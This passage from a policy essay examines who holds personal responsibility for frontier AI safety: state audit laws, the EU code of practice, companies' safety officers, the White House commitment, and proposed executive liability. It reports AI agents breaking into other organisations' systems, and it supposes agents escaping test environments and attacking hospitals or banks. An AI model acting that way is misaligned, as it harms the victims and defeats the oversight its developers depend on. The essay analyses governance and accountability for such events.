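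The auditor could check who controls spending in the same way. A safety lead may have an impressive title and still need another executive's permission to hire a tester or reserve computing time for an evaluation. The auditor would probably learn more about the post from records of refused requests than from its description in the framework. At Kettle Creek, an auditor who followed the safety officer's report from person to person would have reached the operations director in an afternoon.

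It is uncertain whether Illinois auditors will assess whether a senior manager has real authority. The act requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. That expertise helps them judge whether a company tested a model properly, but judging a manager's authority is closer to a bank examiner's work, so the best audit teams would need both skills.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the restrictions the developer may impose in return, such as banning copying and requiring the auditor to read the documents on the company's premises. These precautions are reasonable for details of a model's security, but the act also lets the developer apply them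 to confidential business information. They would be harder to justify for a safety lead's emails about a launch date.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. However, an auditor who describes a safety lead as powerless may reasonably worry about losing next year's contract. Laboratory inspectors do not have this problem, because the government sends them.

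Illinois officials may see less of the report than California officials would have seen under SB 1047, which would have given the attorney general an unredacted copy on request. The Illinois attorney general and the state emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Employee privacy is not one of the listed grounds, so a company would find it harder to redact the name of its safety lead than under New York's 2025 text.

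The act requires a signature only from the lead outside auditor, who must certify the results. The report must also list everyone who took part in the audit. The executive who approved the model's release does not have to put their name to that decision.

### Who pays under each law

All the civil penalties for breaking the main safety requirements fall on the developer.

| Text | Clause about individuals | Who pays | Maximum civil penalty |
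|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed in 2024 and vetoed | Designated senior personnel, and an officer who signs an annual statement | Developer | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, 2025 | None | Large frontier developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Designated senior personnel | Large developer | $10 million, then $30 million |
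| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Three contacts | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act, 2026 | Three contacts, and an audit of senior personnel | Large frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million |

The developer also owes a daily charge, on top of these sums, if it fails to file a disclosure statement; in Illinois this charge is also $1,000. None of the five texts has a clause like those in Canada and Britain that makes a director liable for taking part in the company's offence. SB 1047 would have let a court disregard a company's structure and hold affiliated companies liable if they had been set up to avoid liability, but not the executives who set them up. It would also have penalized auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules, but Illinois kept only the audit requirement and left out those penalties.

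California, New York and Illinois all forbid even smaller frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A company below the $500 million threshold, or the executive who wrote its statement, could therefore break this rule without facing the civil penalty.

The New York texts differ most in what would happen if a developer left the senior post empty. Under the 2025 version, a protocol that designated nobody would not have met the legal definition of a protocol, and the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million before any accident occurred. SB 1047 allowed a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat, so an empty post might have led only to a court order to fill it. Under the three laws now enacted, an empty post is a violation only if the company promised in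 its own framework to fill it.

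## Safety officers in the EU code and in AI companies' own rules

California, New York and Illinois let frontier developers decide whether to appoint a senior safety officer, although in Illinois an auditor will assess how much power any such officer has. The European Union has a more detailed scheme in a voluntary code of practice. Some developers created their own safety posts before any law on frontier AI mentioned such roles.

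### Four jobs in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The act doesn't specify who inside the company should do this work. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), assigns it in the eighth commitment, dividing it into four jobs.

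| Job | Who should hold it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Risk committee |
| Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Top executives who run the activities that create the risks | Head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one top executive who does not run those activities | Chief risk officer |
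| Assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate | A suitable person or committee, supported by internal audit | Head of internal audit |

A company that follows this scheme, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. It can also divide the jobs differently if it defines them clearly at every level from the board to the operational teams. Smaller companies can use a lighter version, in which a single board member is mainly responsible for oversight.

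The job that pathogen law most often leaves out is owning the risk. Under the European scheme, Kettle Creek's operations director would own the risk because she runs the work that creates it. The person who monitors the risk must be one of the top executives, so the safety officer's job would change too. A safety officer of that rank could raise the broken cabinet with the operations director as a colleague instead of sending a memo through the administrator.

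The rule that the monitor must not also run research or products would have prohibited the arrangement at Birmingham, where Henry Bedson both ran the smallpox laboratory and was responsible for its safety.

The scheme could still fail because it allows several executives to own systemic risk together. A head of research and a head of product might each assume that the other is dealing with a problem, as the two organisations at Pirbright did with their drains. Owners also assign parts of the job to operational managers, which is unavoidable in a large company but lets an executive blame a manager when something goes wrong.

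### Money, computing power and names

The code requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with one of these jobs. The resources must include staff, money, access to information, and computing power.

Computing power has no equivalent in the pathogen rules. Testing a model thoroughly takes chips that the company could otherwise use to train the next model or serve customers, so a safety team with a generous salary budget may still be unable to do its job. When Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team researching how to control highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. The code requires only an "appropriate" amount, which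 would be harder to hold a company to than a fifth.

Under the code, companies are also expected to promote a healthy risk culture. Indicators of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These indicators are not separate duties, although EU whistleblower law also applies.

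The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, may not learn the name of anyone responsible. Each signatory must write a safety framework that describes how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and must give the office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The signatory must also explain how it decided to go ahead with each new model. A chart of job titles would probably be enough to show how responsibility is allocated, and the company could explain its decision by describing a process. The code doesn't provide for the office to vet the people who hold these roles. If a chief risk officer resigned and the title stayed on the chart, the company might not have to update its framework.

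The AI Act itself creates one outside post. A developer established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative within it, either a person or a firm, to keep documents and deal with the AI Office. Unlike Canada's licence holder representative, whose role sounds similar, this representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the act. But a representative who sees only the documents the developer sends may have little reason to suspect anything.

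### What the code can enforce

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply by adhering to the code. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that didn't sign could therefore choose not to appoint a chief risk officer, but it would have to persuade the regulator that it managed its risks adequately without one.

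The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that allocates responsibility. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

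The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market, so an individual could be fined for a model released in their own name. But although the European scheme allocates responsibility inside the company, the act gives the Commission no power to fine a company's head of research or chief risk officer for the company's breach.

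The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm acts as an authorised representative for AI developers, so he saw the process from their side. He had found the office very cooperative before August, and thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which a safety officer can use if their employer ignores a warning.

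By October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The questions officials have described publicly are about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had since changed. None of the published accounts mentions a question about which executive owned the risk. The Commission could easily ask this, since the companies' frameworks should already contain the answer.

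Some lawyers think the incidents are outside the AI Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The code, however, asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, an executive could be responsible under the code for testing that the Commission has no power to penalise.

In an open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, joined by researchers and politicians, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. That criticism also applies to the allocation of responsibility. A developer can easily draw an organisation chart, but the AI Office would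 need to interview people to find out whether the chief risk officer had ever changed a decision.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety post is probably the best documented of those that companies have created themselves. The company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The post remained in every version up to the major rewrite of February 2026.

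The second generation of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024, set out the safety officer's powers in most detail. It made the officer responsible for approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models, reviewing major contracts, overseeing the resources for safety work and interpreting the policy. The officer made the key decisions jointly with the chief executive, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

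On paper this is more power than an American Responsible Official or a Canadian safety officer has, since neither has an express right to approve an experiment that the licence or registration already covers. The policy was less clear about what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. The officer would presumably have had to appeal to the board.

Both people known to have held the post at Anthropic were co-founders. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, served for the first year, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. A co-founder can speak to the chief executive as an equal and is hard to dismiss, but a chief science officer also has a large stake in the research he may need to stop. Under the European code, which Anthropic has signed, a chief science officer fits the job of owner well but would be a poor fit for the monitor,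 who must not run research. The company would need another executive as monitor or a good explanation of its alternative.

The officer could also propose changes to the policy with the chief executive, subject to the board's approval. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying this standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but a biological safety officer in Canada can't help to change the regulations that a laboratory must meet.

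The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed what the officer has to enforce. The version in force since 8 July no longer commits the company to keeping its own risks acceptably low regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, those others would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments".

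The policy describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous ones, so the revision seems to have left the formal structure largely unchanged. But an officer's influence depends on the rules as well as the job description. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to halt a training run could point to a written promise to pause. Under the new one, the officer can argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, or warn that the company will have to publish a poor grade against its roadmap. These arguments might persuade a careful chief executive, but they aren't decisive.

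The new policy adds more outside review, which may partly make up for this. Anthropic aims to have credible independent experts review its risk reports. These reviewers can't stop a release, but their careers don't depend on the chief executive. Anthropic also publishes a separate policy on reporting breaches and protecting the staff who report them (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

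OpenAI's head of preparedness leads its work on testing models for dangerous capabilities and planning safeguards. The post has changed hands several times. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, led the team from October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later held the post before moving to another job at the company. In December 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head, and in February 2026 he announced he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

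OpenAI seems to have had no permanent head of preparedness for part of 2025, a year in which it released several major models. No law required it to fill the post.

OpenAI's head of preparedness does not have the final say on releases either. Under the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept it. A safety committee of the board can reverse that decision, but the board can intervene only if its members hear about a disagreement in time.

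The other three developers have relied more on groups than on a single officer. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to internal councils, including one on the safety of highly capable AI. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a leadership team decides whether to release a model and can ask for more tests or safeguards first. Neither framework names one person who is accountable for the result. A council can bring together more expertise than any individual has, but its members can easily avoid personal blame by pointing to a collective decision, as British bankers did.

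xAI's 2025 framework takes an approach closer to British finance. It states an intention to designate a "risk owner" for each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. This could work well if each owner were senior enough, because everyone would know whom to ask about a particular risk. But an intention to designate people is not the same as a published list of them, and the framework doesn't provide a penalty for an owner who neglects the job.

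### Has an officer ever stopped anything?

There seems to be no public record of one of these officers delaying a release against the chief executive's wishes, or of a chief executive overruling one of them. The documented delays came from chief executives. Altman postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

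A safety officer may have asked for either delay in private. Companies rarely publish their internal arguments, and an officer who wins one has no reason to embarrass the boss by announcing it. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an officer who prevents bad releases in private from one who approves everything. They have the same difficulty judging American Responsible Officials from their record.

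In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and judged that this posed little risk. Few companies would have reported such a minor breach, and the disclosure suggests that somebody was comparing the company's conduct with its promises.

The evidence on departures is also thin. Leike is the clearest case of a senior safety figure who resigned and publicly blamed the company's priorities, but he led a research team and had no formal role in approving releases. Madry and Quiñonero Candela moved to other work, which doesn't show that anybody had overruled them.

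More worryingly, OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report on company emails summarised by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball's summary does not mention the head of preparedness. It would be useful to know what happened next if that person received the warnings. If the warnings went to somebody else, the post's responsibilities had a gap.

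### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Meta and Nvidia are not on the Commission's list of signatories to the European code, so for them the commitment was a new public promise about internal oversight.

Duball describes the commitment as a four-point plan. The companies agreed to adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to give the relevant oversight staff enough power. Those staff are to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also agreed to work with independent auditors, and the plan calls for an independent board-level committee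 to review internal progress reports on the controls.

As in the European code, a board committee resembles the body responsible for oversight, and the oversight personnel resemble the monitor. The biggest omission in the published summaries is an equivalent of the owner, the executive who runs research and must answer for the risks it creates. The summaries also don't explain what "sufficient" power is. One company could claim to have empowered its oversight staff by giving them access to a dashboard, which wouldn't have helped much during a hack, while another might give them the more useful power to switch off an agent without asking anyone.

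Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitment. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other." He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the document as a statement of principles.

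Competitors are not well placed to police each other's safety staff. Google can see that an OpenAI model has broken into somebody's network, but it can't see whether OpenAI's oversight personnel asked for a delay the week before. The independent auditors could find out and publish the answer, if the companies let them. American consumer protection law also forbids companies to deceive the public, so a signatory that set up no committee might be taking a legal risk. Proving that a company had broken a promise to give its staff "sufficient" power would be much harder.

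Still, the commitment may be useful inside the companies. A safety manager who has been refused the right to halt an agent can now remind the chief executive what the company signed at the White House, although this is weaker than citing a regulation.

### What each kind of officer can do

A safety officer whom a company appoints voluntarily can cover activities that the law doesn't. If the AI Act's exemption covers testing, no European statute on AI gives anyone the job of stopping a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model, but a company can give its own officer that power immediately. It can also change the officer's job within days when models acquire a new ability, whereas the American rule on Responsible Officials has not changed since 2017.

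The company can also choose somebody very senior, whereas a statute that applies to every laboratory has to describe a job that an ordinary biosafety manager can do. Anthropic could give the post to a co-founder with a say over training and contracts. At Kettle Creek, the equivalent would be making the founder the safety officer, with the right to overrule the operations director. She could probably have arranged the repair in one conversation.

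These arrangements depend on the company's continued support. A chief executive can leave the safety officer's post empty or rewrite the policy the officer enforces, usually without asking a regulator. A statutory officer is harder to remove quietly. In the United States, the government learns when a Responsible Official leaves, and the laboratory can't keep working without a replacement. The official also has a stronger argument against a manager who wants to hide an accident, because failing to report one breaks federal rules as well as company policy.

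Another advantage of a statutory officer, particularly in AI, is that every competitor must have one too. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because it feared that less careful developers would overtake it. An officer at a single company who asks for a month's delay faces the same objection. If the law also gave officers at every frontier developer the same rules on when to stop work, a chief executive could no longer reply that a rival would carry on, unless that rival was in a country without such a law.

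Companies can also make a voluntary post partly binding in law. In California, a large developer can be sued for leaving a safety officer post empty, but only if it promised in its frontier AI framework to maintain one. Anthropic's policy states that the company handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks, so a commitment that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable in California. The security of a safety officer's position therefore depends on which of the company's documents mentions it and how much notice the company must give before removing it.

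## Bills and arguments for making AI executives personally liable

Today, an executive who overrules an AI company's safety officer risks bad publicity and perhaps losing their job. Some politicians, and at least one investor in these companies, want such executives to risk a fine or prison. But most of the federal bills would hold only the company liable. The main exception is a Senate bill on hacking by AI agents, and it is unclear how that bill would make anyone inside a company liable.

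### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Several companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. In the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced the bill. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described it as planned, so the wording may change.

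The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. Whoever runs the agent (the operator) would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both would face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could prosecute alongside the federal government.

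"Should have known" is the language of negligence, which means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. Hawley had described a standard that is harder for prosecutors to prove. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he said the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design, and recklessness usually means seeing a serious risk and ignoring it. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the best models of 2026 are so good at finding security flaws that their developers could hardly deny knowing an agent might hack something. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

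It is harder to tell whether an executive could go to prison. The existing hacking law applies to individuals as well as companies, so a programmer who built a dangerous agent alone could be a "developer" and face jail. When the developer is a company, the reported terms contain nothing like section 37 of Britain's workplace safety act, which makes directors guilty of a company's offence if their neglect allowed it. 葉 reports that Murphy nevertheless said executives could face prison if their products cause harm.

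A prosecutor could try to charge an executive under the general federal rules on aiding a crime or conspiring to commit one. But these normally require that the executive knew about the crime and wanted it to succeed. Suppose a head of research reads that an AI agent has escaped from its test environment, and approves a longer run without fixing the environment first. If the agent then breaks into a hospital's network, the company might be guilty because it should have known better. The head of research was at least careless, but she didn't want the agent to attack a hospital, so a charge of aiding the crime would probably fail. If the senators want her to face prison, they should add a clause covering officers who authorised the conduct or neglected to stop it.

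Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a related problem at a hearing Hawley chaired the day before the announcement. He said hacking laws might not work well because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He suggested letting victims sue AI developers and operators under the hacking law. He also recommended strict liability, or liability without proof of fault, when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Either change would make it easier to win damages from a company but would have little effect on its executives.

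The bill's prospects are poor for now. The other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly talked about staying ahead of China, and President Trump had said in September that existing law was adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

### Federal proposals aimed at companies

A larger group of senators was meanwhile negotiating a broader safety law. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that the law would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators included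 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

The duties under discussion fall on companies, and the reports mention no penalty for an officer. A company might have to show the secretary who made each decision, which would make it easier to trace a bad decision to a person. But part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on how Congress drafted that part, it could displace the Illinois audit of senior safety personnel without requiring a named responsible person instead.

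Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes it as applying only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, roughly the same scale of harm as in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. These provisions cover when the government may act against a model but don't specify what happens to the executive who released it.

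*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes a step further. It would require each large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. The blueprint describes this as a source of "direct accountability" but sets out no personal penalty for the officer. It also proposes a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. This would make it harder to appoint an officer in name only, because examiners who spend months inside a company should find out whether the officer can stop anything. At the state level, only Illinois comes close, with an annual visit from an auditor whom the company pays.

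Other bills in Congress also rely on entity penalties or lawsuits against companies:

- The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 would treat AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), so that people could sue when one harms them.
- A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without first complying with a federal evaluation programme, as Reason (2025) reports.
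- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as described by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

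The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released her draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Very few of the many proposals in Congress about AI companies would change the personal consequences for their executives.

### Lord Holmes's AI responsible officer

In Britain, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond has proposed an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would require ministers to make regulations obliging every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI responsible officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. The bill passed the House of Lords in 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election, and Lord Holmes introduced it again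 in March 2025.

The bill covers far more businesses than the American laws do. A hairdresser with an automated booking assistant would need an officer, and so would a company training a frontier model. For the hairdresser, the post would almost certainly be a formality. It might have some effect at the frontier developer, but the bill requires the officer to achieve a result without providing the necessary money or authority. American Responsible Officials already have this problem.

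Holmes's bill doesn't settle whether the officer would be personally liable. It lets the regulations create offences and impose penalties, so a minister could fine the officer, the business or both. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support.

### An investor asks for personal consequences

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues for going further than naming a responsible executive. Giorgos Tsetis co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

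He argues that holding only the company responsible is not enough, because a fine is often tiny beside a large AI company's revenue and becomes an ordinary expense. The executives may make billions from a release and lose nothing personally if it endangers the public. He points out that an AI executive who misstates the company's revenue to investors can already be personally liable, while one whose decision contributes to a large cyberattack faces no comparable risk.

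His evidence is his own experience at Nutrafol. He says fear of personal liability kept him awake and made him look for dangers that weren't on the safety checklist. It also made him want bad news early, before his staff had softened it, and made him more willing to delay a product. This is a believable account of how deterrence works, and it describes what was missing at Kettle Creek, but it is one founder's memory of a business that went well.

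Tsetis would impose personal consequences only on executives who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis's shareholdings could bias him in either direction. A law that made executives delay releases might cost him money, at least temporarily. But he believes that accountability builds the trust a company needs to sell its products, and if he is right, the law would raise the value of his shares. His argument should be judged on its merits, and its weakest part is the word "know". If executives are liable only for what they know, a nervous executive has a reason to avoid reading the safety team's reports. Tsetis wanted to hear bad news early because the law in his own industry, as he describes it,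 makes the people in charge responsible for what they sell, so he is proposing a gentler rule for AI executives than the one he says worked on him.

### Liability by position in food and drug law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers supplements and makes it a crime to sell contaminated or falsely labelled food and drugs. In two cases under this act, the Supreme Court developed the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which is the strongest American precedent for holding executives liable because of their position.

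Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some drugs it shipped were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the defects. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that the public can't protect itself against bad medicine, so the law may put the burden on people in a position to prevent it.

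John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rodents in an Acme warehouse in Philadelphia in 1970 and in another in Baltimore in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about Baltimore. He asked his staff, who told him that a vice-president was dealing with it, but inspectors found more signs of rodents in March 1972. Park was convicted and fined $250. He argued that he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, partly because the earlier trouble in Philadelphia had given him reason to doubt that his system for delegating was working.

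An AI executive could easily end up in Park's position. For example, an outside tester might report that a company's agents can get out of their test environment, the chief executive might pass the report to a vice-president, and the agents might get out again six months later. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, the chief executive would have to explain why nobody had fixed the problem after the first warning, and could not use the company's size as an excuse.

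The doctrine has limits besides the defence that prevention was impossible. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A first offence under the food and drug act carries at most a year in prison. The doctrine also applies only where a law has already created an offence. Congress has made it a crime to ship contaminated food but not to release an inadequately tested AI model, so a prosecutor couldn't simply apply *Park* to an AI company.

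Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, and its best-known modern cases ended in guilty pleas. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a misbranding offence that didn't require proof they knew of the company's false marketing. They received probation and agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million. The health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, although a court later told it to justify the length of the ban. Jack and Peter DeCoster, the father and son who ran an Iowa egg company, each received three months in prison in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak with nearly 2,000 reported illnesses.

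The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the constitution did not allow prison for an offence they had not known about. They lost, but one of the two judges in the majority wrote that the doctrine requires at least negligence, and the third judge dissented. Under the FDA's manual, staff should also consider how serious and obvious a violation was, and whether it was part of a pattern, before recommending a prosecution. In practice, then, liability by position has come to resemble liability for serious carelessness by someone with the power to prevent harm.

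That makes the doctrine a better model for AI than its critics suggest, if the offence is narrow. An offence of releasing a model without the legally required tests would work, because the executive who approves releases can check beforehand whether the tests took place. An offence of releasing a model that later causes harm would be much less fair, because even a careful executive can't be sure what a new model will do.

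### When no manager has a guilty mind

That uncertainty underlies the most serious argument against relying on personal liability. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, points out that an AI system may cause harm without any human or company having the knowledge or intent that an offence requires. While doing a harmless task, for example, an agent might break into a bank in a way that nobody at the developer had imagined. If the law can hold the company liable only by attributing a guilty individual's fault to it, then neither an individual nor the company is liable.

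Petrin, who teaches corporate law at York University in Toronto, therefore favours judging the enterprise as a whole. American courts have sometimes combined the acts or knowledge of several employees and attributed them to the company. If one team at a developer knew that an agent had reached the internet, and another knew that the same agent had obtained working passwords, a court could treat the company as knowing both facts. Petrin expects that, in the long term, AI will push the law towards corporate liability in which managers' personal fault plays only a marginal role.

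Petrin doesn't think that harms without anyone at fault are common at present, because a harm can usually be traced to a failure in design, training, testing, warning or supervision. This weakens the case for excluding individuals from liability, since failures in testing and supervision often begin with somebody's decision about money or time. His argument is strongest for harms nobody foresaw and much weaker when an executive received a report of the problem and did nothing.

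Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, also prefers to prosecute companies. He proposes a new offence under which prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the AI system intended or what any manager knew. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions to prevent the harm.

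A simpler alternative, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's, much as American law already treats an employee's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. He adds that a court would have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which may be expensive to investigate and hard to prove.

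The offence Slabe proposes would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. Parliament dropped a similar reversal of the burden for senior managers in British banks before it took effect, but the reversal is easier to justify for a company, which can't go to prison. Slabe expects few convictions, but hopes the prospect of a public trial of its safeguards would change how a company behaves. Such a trial would also reveal which executives had approved the safeguards, though none of them would be a defendant.

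Slabe has no general objection to punishing individuals. He led the introduction of Australia's workplace manslaughter offences, under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death. The two approaches can work together, and Canada's pathogen act already combines them.

### From the manager's crime to the company's

English law has recently made it easier to convict companies, but this change does not make executives personally liable. Traditionally, a company could be guilty of most serious crimes only if its "directing mind", usually someone at or near board level, had the necessary guilty mind. In a 1971 case about overpriced washing powder, the House of Lords held that a Tesco store manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's. Large companies benefited most from this rule because their boards are furthest from the work.

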